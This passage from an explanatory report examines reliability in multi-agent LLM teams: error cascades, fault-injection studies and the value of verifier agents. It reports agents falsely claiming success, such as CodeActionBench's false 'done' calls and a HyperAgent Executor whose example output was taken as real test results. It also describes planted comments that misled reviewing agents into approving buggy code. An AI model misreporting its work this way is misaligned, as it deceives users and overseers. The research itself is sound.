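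Language models are also poor at spotting false claims of success from a transcript. Advani had five models judge the customer-service runs, using several prompts. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a genuine one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges tended to trust confident language, but neither removing the agent's closing message nor giving them the full task specification solved the problem. These judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are older than today's leading models. They also had only the transcript, whereas a verifier with database access could have checked whether the refund existed.

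An external test provides this kind of evidence. Sebin and colleagues recommend that an agent repairing a computer system should have to show that the problem is fixed, for example that an alert has cleared, before it may stop. But a team can pass a weak test with bad work, as happened with MetaGPT's chess tests. A faulty test can also keep a team working on a solution that is already correct, as could have happened with some of the tests in the study by Hua and colleagues.

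Because any of these conditions may never be met, a team also needs a limit on rounds, time or cost, like the one in the revised ChatDev. Sebin and colleagues recommend putting stop conditions and loop detectors outside the model. They cite gains of up to 53% from structural changes such as stricter control of termination, compared with about 15.6% from better prompts. The larger figure covers other changes too, such as adding an agent to summarise the work so far, so it doesn't measure the effect of a better stopping rule alone.

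A limit also makes the agents' own judgement harder to measure. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write code to control a robot and call a function named "done" when they have finished or can't proceed. Astra, a leading OpenAI model, ended 96% of its attempts by calling "done" and falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts. For Claude Opus, these figures were 84% and 34.2% in one setup, and 72% and 26.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Opus appears more honest in Claude Code, but this may be partly because it called "done" less often there and so had fewer opportunities to make a false claim.

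The user needs to know when a limit has ended a run. Magentic-One's Orchestrator gives its best guess if the team runs out of time or attempts. Unless it labels the answer as a guess, the user may think the team finished the work.

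## How one agent's error spreads to the others

Agents, like users, may act on an unlabelled guess as if it were an established result. A cascading error is an error that later agents accept as fact and build on. Suppose the architect of the chess game writes in the design document that a king may castle while in check, which is illegal. The programmer and the tester both follow the document, so the code allows the move and the test expects it. The game then passes the test despite the error.

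### Cascades and shared errors

The same faulty game could result even if no error spread between the agents. If all three run on the same model, the programmer and the tester might have got castling wrong even without the architect's document. The traces would look almost identical, but a researcher could tell the two cases apart by correcting the document and rerunning the later steps. If the programmer then gets castling right, the error came from the architect, and if not, the agents share it.

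Checking the design before the programmer reads it can stop an error from cascading. An error that the agents share calls for a check against something outside the model, such as the published rules of chess. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams of independent agents and 4.4-fold in centralized teams. The larger figure can't measure cascades, because independent agents don't read each other's messages.

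Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gave the same false material either to every agent that read the shared input or to a single agent. When only one agent received it, any effect on the others must have come through the team's messages.

They ran each team twice on the same question, with and without the false material, and had a language model score how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs. From these scores they estimated two matrices for each agent, A and M:

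change in input = A × (change in the source material and in earlier agents' outputs)
change in output = M × change in input

With only one kind of error, M is a single number. If A is 1, an agent with an M of 0.5 passes on half of the change it receives, and three such agents in a row pass on an eighth. An agent with an M above 1 enlarges the error. Combining these estimates along the message path predicted fairly well which conditions were most vulnerable. The rank correlation with the measured effect averaged 0.84 across three Qwen models, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final effect directly. These scores measure how much the content changes, not how often the team fails. Yu and colleagues did measure accuracy when they used their method to choose which agent should receive retrieved documents, and it averaged 19 percentage points higher than in a team without retrieval.

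### From an example to an accepted result

HyperAgent's attempt to repair matplotlib shows how an error can start to spread between agents. The Executor produced test output and remarked, "The above output is just an example". The Planner replied, "Thank you for running the test and providing the results", and Cemri and colleagues conclude that the Planner assumed the tests had passed. The Executor may have written what a test result would look like instead of running the test, in which case the output could not show whether the chart's sliders worked.

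An invented example does little harm if every agent knows it is invented, but it can mislead the next agent if the warning is missing or that agent overlooks it. HyperAgent logs an agent's working notes separately from its messages to the Planner. Cemri and colleagues don't print the messages around the two remarks, so the handoff may have omitted the warning, or the Planner may have overlooked it.

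For the error to spread, the receiving agent then has to treat the claim as fact. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a function that was supposed to report whether a bank balance ever fell below zero but returned "false" when it did. An agent reading the code noticed the bug. When the researchers added a comment to the faulty line claiming that the bug had been corrected, the agent approved the code. They report that such comments misled all six teams they studied.

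Contradictory evidence can still stop the error at this point. In HyperAgent's Flask run, the Editor falsely reported an edit, but the error didn't spread because the Executor's test failed. In the matplotlib run, the false information was about the test itself, so the team lost the check most likely to expose a mistake.

An error becomes harder to undo as the team builds on it. If a programmer on the chess team later corrects the castling rule in the code, the code will fail the team's own test and contradict its design document. The team then has to correct the test and the document too, and until it does, each seems to confirm the other.

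Agents can also rely on a faulty working environment. In another HyperAgent run, the team was changing scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The Executor found that the installation was broken, replaced it with a fresh copy, and told the Planner the problem was resolved. A fresh copy would normally be the published version, without the team's changes. If so, later tests may have run on the wrong code, and their results would not have shown whether the team's changes worked. Cemri and colleagues use this run to illustrate lost conversation history and don't discuss this possibility.

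### The arithmetic of a chain

A simple calculation often serves to show why long chains of agents are fragile. Suppose five agents work in sequence and each gets its part right 95% of the time. The chance that all five do is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If a check after each stage repairs half of that stage's errors, only 2.5% of outputs remain wrong at each stage, and the chance of success rises to

0.975⁵ ≈ 0.88

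This includes a check on the last agent's work before it reaches the user. The result is 86% with checks only at the four handoffs between agents.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every unrepaired error ruins the result, and that repairs never introduce new errors. None of these assumptions holds in real teams.

Agents tend to fail on the same difficult tasks, particularly when they share a model. In the extreme case, all five agents fail on the same 5% of tasks and the team succeeds 95% of the time, so multiplying the agents' individual success rates can make a chain look less reliable than it is. But a checker that uses the same model would probably struggle with those tasks too, and might repair far fewer than half of the errors.

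Some errors don't decide the outcome, and Huang, Narechania and Sinha studied these in both successful and failed runs. If only one error in five were fatal, the five-stage chain would succeed about 95% of the time without any checks.

A checker can also spoil correct outputs, and even a low rate of spoiling can cancel out its repairs. Each stage produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so a checker that repairs half of the wrong outputs but spoils 2.6% of the correct ones leaves the stage about 95% correct, the same as without the checker.

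The usual figures therefore can't predict how reliable a particular team will be. Planting errors in a working team and measuring the damage is a more direct approach.

### Teams with one faulty agent

Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of six teams, using two methods. In one, a language model rewrote the agent's role prompt so that the agent still did its job but made errors that were hard to notice. In the other, software intercepted the agent's messages and had GPT-3.5 replace some lines (a fifth by default) with wrong ones. The other agents got no notice of either change. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and did four kinds of task: programming, trick arithmetic questions, translation, and judging which of two chatbot answers was better.

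The version published in 2025 gives these average losses on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Arrangement | Teams | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: messages go one way | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7 |
| Flat: agents answer each other | Camel, SPP | 10.5 |
| Hierarchical: a mixture of both, with an agent at the top | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5 |

The paper's conclusion instead reports losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical teams, one for each method, which is inconsistent with an average of 5.5. These figures may be left over from an earlier draft.

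Huang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to a higher-level agent that can compare several answers to the same subtask. In MAD, a debating team, a judge sees answers from both the faulty debater and the other debater, whereas MetaGPT's faulty engineer is the only agent writing the code. A manager like Magentic-One's Orchestrator normally gives each step to one specialist and has no second answer to compare, so adding such a manager may not limit losses in the same way.

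The comparison is also rough. Self-collaboration and SPP were tested only on the programming task, so the other three tasks had just one linear team and one flat team. All six teams used direct messages without broadcasting, so MetaGPT seems to have run without the shared message pool it normally uses.

Programming had the largest average loss, at 22.6, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging answers and 4.7 for translation. One wrong line can break a program, whereas one wrong word may only make a translation a little worse. Valid code that did the wrong thing caused more damage than syntax errors, probably because it looks much like correct code.

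Obvious errors sometimes did less harm than subtle ones. For three of the teams, programming scores rose when the share of faulty lines in a message increased from 40% to 60%, because other agents noticed that something was wrong and asked for a correction. In one Camel run, the researchers planted a bug in a function that already had one. A second agent objected to the planted bug, and the first agent fixed both.

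Huang, Zhou and colleagues then tried two remedies. The "Challenger" is an addition to every role prompt that lets agents challenge each other's work. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects it. Self-collaboration, a team with an analyst, a programmer and a tester, scored as follows on HumanEval, the set of programming exercises:

| Team | No planted errors | Rewritten role prompt | Altered messages |
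|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| With Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| With Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| With both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

With the rewritten role prompt, the two remedies together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or 96.4%. This is the paper's headline figure, and it applies to one team, one task and one way of planting errors.

The column without planted errors matters more for ordinary use. The two remedies raised that score from 76.2 to 76.8, or one more exercise out of 164. They fixed very few of the team's own errors, although they undid almost all of the deliberate damage. A likely reason is that the model could already solve the exercises that the faulty agent had spoiled, so the other agents could recognise what was wrong. The exercises that the team failed without interference were hard for the model, so another agent on the same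 model had little to add.

Errors may do more harm when they come from an agent that assigns work than from one that carries it out. MetaGPT solved 22.0% of the exercises when its product manager was faulty and 26.8% when its engineer was, and Camel showed a similar gap. But each gap is only seven or eight exercises and could be due to chance.

### Fifteen kinds of planted fault

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted a wider range of faults in three teams running on newer models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT solved the HumanEval exercises, Table-Critic answered questions about tables, and Camel shopped in a simulated online store. Table-Critic has a judge agent that checks each answer and starts a round of corrections if it finds a mistake. The researchers created 15 types of fault by changing prompts, rewriting responses or misdirecting messages, and measured each team's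 robustness as

robustness score = tasks still solved with the fault / tasks solved without it

The planted "hallucination" is closest to a natural cascade. GPT-5-mini rewrote an agent's output to add plausible falsehoods or invented reasoning, or to replace words such as "likely" with definite statements. MetaGPT still solved 45% of the tasks it had previously solved with GPT-5, and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues attribute the better result to GPT-5 comparing what it received with the original task, which MetaGPT's message pool kept available. These percentages cover all the types of rewrite together, so the effect of removing words such as "likely" alone is unknown.

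For some other faults, the two teams scored as follows, with ranges covering both models:

| Planted fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Two conflicting roles in one prompt | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| An order to trust another agent completely | 0% | 6–71% |
| A contradictory or vague user request | At most 14% | 17–41% |

The researchers told Table-Critic's judge to accept the answering agent's work without checking it, then planted errors in that work. The robustness score was 6% with GPT-5 but 71% with DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek-V3 often disobeyed and checked the work anyway. Few designers would write such an order, but telling a programmer agent to implement the architect's design exactly could have a similar effect if the design is wrong. A more obedient model would be more likely to copy the error.

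Fixing a fault also didn't always save the task. When the fault was a wrong tool, a wrong argument or a badly formatted request, teams responded in at least 85% of cases and always corrected the immediate error, yet as few as about 61% of tasks then succeeded. For the planted hallucinations, Jia and colleagues report that agents responded in their reasoning in 100% of cases, but they count accepting the misinformation in full as a response, so this figure isn't a detection rate.

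Table-Critic's results suggest that a loop of checking and correcting contains errors better than a line of agents does. But the two teams did different work, so the task may explain part of the gap. Jia and colleagues also ran each condition only once per task. Even without faults, Camel solved only 33% to 38% of its shopping tasks, and it would probably have failed some of these on a second fault-free attempt. Its robustness scores therefore probably overstate the harm from the faults.

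### A second route to the evidence

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, interfered with the messages between agents but not with the agents' reasoning. Some messages never arrived, and others arrived late, damaged or incomplete. In more than 29,000 runs, 15,882 planted faults took effect, and 80.2% of the affected runs failed.

Their ranking of team arrangements contradicts the one from Huang, Zhou and colleagues. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs with communication faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. The two studies used different teams and faults, but both results may arise because a team can succeed despite a fault if the agent that makes the decision has another way to get the information.

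The flat teams' advantage came almost entirely from the last handoff, where evidence goes to the agent that verifies the result or makes the decision. When this message failed to arrive, the flat teams' success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the others', because the receiving agent could often get the evidence by another path. When the fault affected an earlier instruction or tool result, the difference was less than 0.7 points. In matched comparisons, switching to a flat team rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%, since a better model still lacked the missing evidence.

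A second route to the evidence does not help if the same fault affects both routes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that measures to recover evidence stopped working when the fault reached every available source.

The simplest second route may be to give every agent the user's original request. In the chain that *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models, each agent receives the original prompt along with all earlier outputs. An agent could then notice that the user asked for a drawing app but the requirements document describes a colour meter. The request wouldn't help it catch the castling error, because a user who asks for a chess game is unlikely to spell out the rules.

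### Whether structured documents stop the spread

Hong and colleagues gave MetaGPT's agents documents to fill in because they expected free conversation to distort information. Some evidence supports them. When Jia and colleagues removed key information from the agents' messages, MetaGPT kept over 90% of its successes, compared with about 67% for Camel, whose two agents talk to each other. MetaGPT's agents could retrieve the missing information from the shared message pool. MetaGPT also kept over 93% of its successes when messages were duplicated, went in circles or reached the wrong agents, because ordinary code filtered out such messages. In the MAST data, too, MetaGPT had far fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev.

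But these benefits mostly concern lost or misdirected information. MetaGPT did badly when the documents contained plausible falsehoods, and it had more verification failures than ChatDev. A format check can confirm that a field contains text, but not that the text is true. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that 20.7% of failed runs with complete detection records gave no immediate sign of failure. This rose to 76.2% when only part of a message had arrived. In their illustration, the Verifier accepts a message that is correctly formatted but has lost some of the required evidence.

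A false claim may also look more reliable in a neat document than in a hesitant chat message. The comment that misled agents into approving faulty code is some evidence for this, since the agents relied on a short statement more than on the code beside it. But none of these experiments put the same false claim into both a chat message and a formal document, so they don't show how much more credible the format makes it.

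The effect probably depends on what information the document requires. HyperAgent's two message fields, background and request, don't require an agent to state how it knows something. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that an error seems more authoritative each time an agent relays it. The paper describes a system in which every message includes a record of where its information came from, so that people can trace an error and reverse its effects.

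For a test report, ordinary software could fill in this record by noting which command ran, when, and whether it succeeded. The Planner in the matplotlib run could then have seen whether the Executor had run a test, but not whether the test covered the bug.

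## Whether adding a checking agent improves reliability

A test that misses the bug costs the team time and catches nothing. Adding a verifier, or a manager that also checks, is worthwhile only if four premises hold:

- The checker notices errors that the worker misses.
- Its objections change the result.
- It removes more failures than it adds.
- The gain is larger than what the same computing budget would buy with a single agent.

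To test the premise about budgets, researchers need to compare a team with a single agent that has equal resources. They can test the other three premises by measuring how well verifiers judge, or by adding a verifier to an existing team and seeing what changes.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect verifier

Suppose a worker agent gets 70 of 100 answers right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones:

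| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 18 |

Of the 75 answers the verifier accepts, 63 (84%) are right, compared with 70% without the verifier. If it instead accepted 80% of the wrong answers, or 24 of them, only 72% of the accepted answers would be right.

Many teams send rejected work back for another attempt. If every attempt has the same chance of being right, regardless of earlier ones, this can't raise the 84%, because each batch of retries contains right and wrong answers in the same proportions as the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance that such a team ends up with a right answer when it may try N times:

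(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is right and the verifier accepts it (0.63 in the example), and s is the chance that the verifier accepts it at all (0.75). As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and leaves a/s, which is 0.84. For the two verifiers in the example, the formula gives:

| Attempts allowed | 40% false acceptance | 80% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
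| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 79% | 71% |
| 3 | 83% | 72% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 72% |

With only one attempt, both teams do worse than the worker alone, because the verifier rejects seven right answers and nothing replaces them. Iyengar found a similar loss on a set of real software bugs. An agent fixed 32.5% of them at the first attempt, but the figure fell to 25.1% when the system discarded fixes that a language model had flagged as doubtful. Iyengar's planning method, which came close to the best possible choices on these bugs, used no verifier for a single attempt, a lenient one for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

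Being strict isn't enough by itself. The quality of the accepted answers depends on the ratio between the verifier's two acceptance rates:

odds of being right after the check = odds before × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

In the example, the odds that an accepted answer is right are 70/30 × 90/40 = 5.25, a probability of 84%. A stricter verifier that accepted 45% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would have the same ratio, so its accepted answers would still be right 84% of the time, but it would reject about 62% of all answers instead of 25%. Telling a reviewer agent to be more critical therefore makes accepted answers more reliable only if it reduces the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger proportion than the rate for right ones.

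The formula also assumes that all the questions are equally hard for the worker. At the opposite extreme, the worker always gets 70 of the questions right and always gets the other 30 wrong. A team that retries until the verifier accepts something will finish with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, the same as without a verifier. It would do better to give up on a question after a few rejections and report it as unsolved.

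Real tasks fall in between. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, was right in 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer on 96% of them. The true figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. On most of those, even a perfect verifier would have had no right answer to choose.

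### How often models make the same mistake

The false acceptance rate of 40% is an average, and the value of a second reviewer depends on which wrong answers the first one accepts. For a chess program, a second reviewer is very useful if it catches every error the first one accepts, but it adds almost nothing if both have the same wrong idea about castling.

Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models that had judged answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On average, the models accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. If a worker is right 70% of the time, 81% of the answers accepted by a checker with similar rates would be right. But about a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

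Asking more judges didn't help on mathematics problems. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine. The majority accepted slightly more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones, and the share of problems solved changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using the majority raised the share solved by 1.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the number of answers to choose from. The majority accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge did. The judges seem to have made more varied mistakes about science than about mathematics, though the candidate answers all came from one older model, Llama-3.1-70B.

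Models also share errors in larger comparisons. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

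Models from the same company had matching errors more often, which supports the common advice to take the verifier from a different company. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where known, architecture. Using a verifier from a different company may therefore help less as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This overrated weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right when the key contained the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. A verifier agent normally reads the reasoning as well as the answer, so it may do better than a fixed key, but a weak model checking a strong one still risks rejecting good work.

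Models also seem to be especially likely to accept their own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images. They did so in a fresh context, without being told which model had produced each answer. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the verifier had produced it, even after adjusting for how readily each verifier accepted wrong answers in general and how hard each answer was to reject.

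A fresh context can still help. A 2025 study by Tsui, cited in Han's *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), found that 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves, but could catch the same errors when these appeared to come from elsewhere. A reviewer that runs on the programmer's model may therefore catch mistakes that the programmer would miss when rereading its own work, though it will probably catch fewer than an equally capable reviewer running on another model.

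Models show a similar bias when they choose between answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare pairs of answers. Each family favoured its own answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, after correction for answer quality. The order of the answers had a larger effect, and swapping them reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. A team that asks a verifier to choose between two programs should therefore ask twice, once in each order.

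### What a panel of checkers adds

Designers sometimes add several verifiers and take a vote. The value of a panel depends on ρ, the correlation between its members' verdicts. A standard formula converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports correlations (ρ) of 0.34 to 0.51 for panels of judges that predicted the results of A/B tests. In these tests, a company shows its users two versions of something and measures which works better. At those correlations, sixteen votes carried as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones, and the limit for any number of votes is 1/ρ, or two to three. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcome.

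*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar figure for a more varied panel. Its nine judges came from seven model families and decided how pairs of sentences were logically related. Together they were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in the group. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

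Some claims about reliability assume that agents err independently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), by Patel, Surendira and colleagues at the company Lyzr, calculates that if five agents are each wrong 5% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 0.11% of the time. The paper justifies the assumption partly on the grounds that the agents use different random seeds. A different seed can prevent an error that the model makes only occasionally, but not one that it makes every time.

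Checks in sequence have the same weakness. Han considers a team that releases an answer only if every check accepts it. Let α be the chance that a check misses a particular error. The share of released answers that are right after k checks is

p / (p + (1 − p) × average of αᵏ)

where p is the share that were right to begin with, and the checks never reject a right answer. If α is 0.3 for every error, two checks miss 9% of errors and three miss 2.7%. But if 30% of the errors fool every check and the rest fool none, a hundred checks still miss 30%.

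Han works through a case between these extremes. Half the answers are right at the start, a check misses 30% of errors on average, and the correlation between checks is 0.3:

| Checks | Right answers if checks were independent | Right answers with correlated checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

A designer who assumed the checks were independent would expect about one wrong answer in 400 after five checks, but would get one in 21. Most errors that survive the early checks are ones that this kind of check tends to miss, so later checks have less and less effect.

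Real checks also reject right answers, and Han shows that a long enough series of them can do more harm than good. In one of his examples, a check accepts on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The first check helps, but after many checks the few surviving answers are mostly wrong, because wrong answers that nearly always pass outnumber right answers that do. Han's calculations use invented data, so they show that this can happen but not how often. He advises changing the kind of check, for example by using another model family or a tool, instead of repeating the same kind.

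### Why running the program is different

A reviewer that reads a chess program and a tester that runs it may use the same model, but the tester gets information that the model didn't produce, such as whether the program crashes. The reviewer relies on the same knowledge that the programmer used to write the code, so it is more likely to miss the programmer's mistakes.

Running the program removes only part of this overlap, because someone still has to decide what to test and what the result should be. For example, a tester that misunderstands castling will write a test that confirms the mistake.

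Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often programs that pass ordinary tests are still wrong. They had models write many programs for two sets of short exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, used the original tests as the verifier, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to find which accepted programs worked. Accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. Some weaker models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their accepted programs were faulty.

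Errors made by stronger models are harder to catch. Iyengar reports that the original HumanEval tests accepted 31% of the wrong programs written by GPT-4o, but only 1.5% of those written by Vicuna-7B, an early small model. This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, because stronger models also make fewer errors.

Suppose the weak model solves 10% of the exercises and the strong one 85% (both rates are invented), and the tests accept every correct program. In 1,000 attempts by the weak model, about 14 wrong programs would pass along with 100 correct ones, so 12% of its accepted programs would be faulty. For the strong model, about 47 wrong programs would pass along with 850 correct ones, so 5% would be faulty. The strong model is still the safer choice, but the tests improve its results less.

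Retrying until a program passes can also backfire if releasing a faulty program is harmful. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each faulty one that passed. The best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even when the attempts themselves carried no penalty. A team needs many attempts mainly on the hardest exercises, where a program that passes is also most likely to be wrong. When the penalty exceeded the value of a correct program, the best policy for some weak models was to make no attempts.

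People wrote those tests. Stroebl and colleagues do not settle what happens when a model writes them, as it does in most agent teams. *CLI-Universe*, which generates practice tasks for training agents, takes two precautions that a team could copy. One agent writes the tests and another writes the solution, and neither sees the other's output. The tests must also fail before the solution runs and pass afterwards.

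Requiring tests to fail before the program is written catches those that pass no matter what. It wouldn't have caught MetaGPT's weak chess tests, because they would have failed with no program and passed with one that accepted every move. A team could expose such tests by running them on a deliberately broken version of the game in which the bishop moves like a rook. If the tests still pass, they don't adequately check how the bishop moves.

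Good tests can be nearly perfect verifiers for some tasks. Iyengar ran more than 80,000 programs written for CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, and found that wrong programs rarely passed the public tests. Performance there was limited by the models' ability to solve the problems, so a better checker could have added little.

### Stronger checking in ChatDev and MathChat

A verifier that judges well is useful only if the worker acts on its objections. In a retry loop, a rejection at least forces another attempt. A good objection can also identify what to fix, which gives the next attempt a better chance of success than the first.

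Returning the verifier's objections to the worker can raise accuracy above the 84% limit in the example, but not by much. The verifier accepted 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones in the first round. Even if the worker then corrected all 25 rejected answers and the verifier accepted every correction, only 88 of the 100 answers would be right, because the worker never receives an objection to the 12 wrong answers already accepted. If the verifier accepted 80% of wrong answers, perfect correction would give 76 right answers.

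Cemri and colleagues changed the checking in two teams and measured the effect. In ChatDev, they tried new role prompts and, separately, the review loop that ends when the chief technology officer agent is satisfied. The results on 32 small programs and on HumanEval were:

| Version of ChatDev | 32 programs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New role prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
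| Review loop | 40.6% | 91.5% |

On the small programs, the version with the new prompts completed three more tasks than the original, and the version with the loop completed five more. On HumanEval, the version with the loop solved about three more of the 164 exercises. These are all improvements, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

It is also unclear what caused the gains. The new prompts told the verifiers to look for edge cases specific to the task, but they also let only superior agents end a conversation, so the gain with these prompts may come from longer discussions as much as from better checks. The paper's main text attributes the larger gain to an added step that checks the program against the task's overall objective, while its appendix describes the loop.

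The two descriptions may refer to the same change, but they suggest different lessons. If checking against the objective made the difference, a designer could add one such check at the end. If the loop made the difference, the team may have benefited mostly from extra rounds to improve its program, and a single agent given the same number of rounds might have gained as much.

The experiment with MathChat is more informative because it compares a separate verifier with an instruction to verify. Cemri and colleagues ran each version six times on 200 school mathematics problems. One version kept the original two agents but gave them a clearer prompt, which told the solver to check its solution step by step before answering. The other had three agents: a solver that reasoned without tools, a coder that wrote and ran programs, and a verifier that reviewed the discussion and was the only agent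 that could end it.

| Version of MathChat | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Clearer prompt with a checking step | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Solver, coder and verifier | 85.50% | 88.83% |

With GPT-4, the team with a verifier solved one or two more problems than the original on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4). With the clearer prompt, the team solved ten more. With GPT-4o, both versions were better than the original (p = 0.03), but the verifier team was no better than the clearer prompt alone. If the test was a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, as seems likely, 0.03 is the lowest p-value possible with six repetitions, so each new version probably beat the original in all six.

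The gain from the clearer prompt may not be due to checking. The prompt also told the agent to answer "None" if a problem lacked necessary data, as some MathChat problems do, including the one about the aquarium. Testing a prompt with that instruction but no checking step would have separated the two effects. Either way, adding a few sentences to the prompt helped this team at least as much as adding an agent, so a designer should try changing the prompt first.

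### Whether the failures move elsewhere

A verifier could remove one kind of failure and create another. A reviewer might catch more bugs but also keep the team going over finished code. The MAST counts seem to show such a trade between ChatDev, with its review and testing phases, and MetaGPT. These are the totals for 100 runs of each combination, including premature termination under verification faults, as MAST does:

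| Model | ChatDev: verification | ChatDev: all other | MetaGPT: verification | MetaGPT: all other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 29 | 264 | 130 | 83 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 161 | 640 | 137 | 443 |

With Qwen, verification faults made up 10% of ChatDev's total and 61% of MetaGPT's. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT again had more verification faults than ChatDev and fewer faults of other kinds. With CodeLlama, ChatDev had more of both. ChatDev's review and testing may reduce verification faults while adding others, but not with every model.

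Even in the Qwen totals, much of the difference between the two teams comes from their opposite stopping faults. ChatDev has 181 more faults than MetaGPT outside verification, and missed endings and repeated steps account for 152 of them. MetaGPT has 101 more verification faults than ChatDev, and premature termination accounts for 46 of them.

Comparing ChatDev with MetaGPT can't isolate the effect of a verifier, because both include some checking and they differ in many other ways. Isolating that effect would require comparing the same team with and without a verifier.

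The labels could also make failures appear to have moved. A team that never checks its work can be labeled as missing verification, but not as verifying incorrectly. If it added a reviewer that approved everything, some failures would be labeled as incorrect verification instead of missing verification, although the same faulty programs would reach the user.

Better evidence comes from labelling the same team's runs before and after a change. Cemri and colleagues did this for ChatDev and MathChat, and their automated annotator found fewer failures across the different modes after the changes. Structural changes reduced failures more than prompt changes did. This is some evidence that the failures didn't simply move from one mode to another, at least in these teams. But the structural changes added more than a verifier, and the annotator misses many rare faults, so it might have missed new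 ones.

A decisive test would run the same team on the same tasks with and without the verifier, change nothing else, and judge the finished programs with hidden tests. Researchers could then count how often the verifier fixed a wrong program, broke a correct one, left a correct one unchanged, or left a wrong one unchanged. Its net effect would be the number of programs it fixed minus the number it broke. The labels in the traces would show whether the fixes came with loops, delays or ignored messages.

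### Checkers with evidence of their own

The TeamBench runs come closer to this test, and their pass rate fell without the Verifier. But that Verifier had read the full requirements, so it could notice omissions that the Executor could not see. The Inspector that Huang, Zhou and colleagues added to a programming team did not have this advantage, and it barely changed the score when nobody had planted errors.

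A newer design lets the checker gather its own evidence by using the application it checks. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes a system with a planner, a generator and an evaluator. According to OE Global's summary, *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications*, the planner turns a short request into a detailed specification and the generator builds the application in stages. The evaluator then operates the running application through Playwright, a browser-control tool, and sends back feedback based on written criteria.

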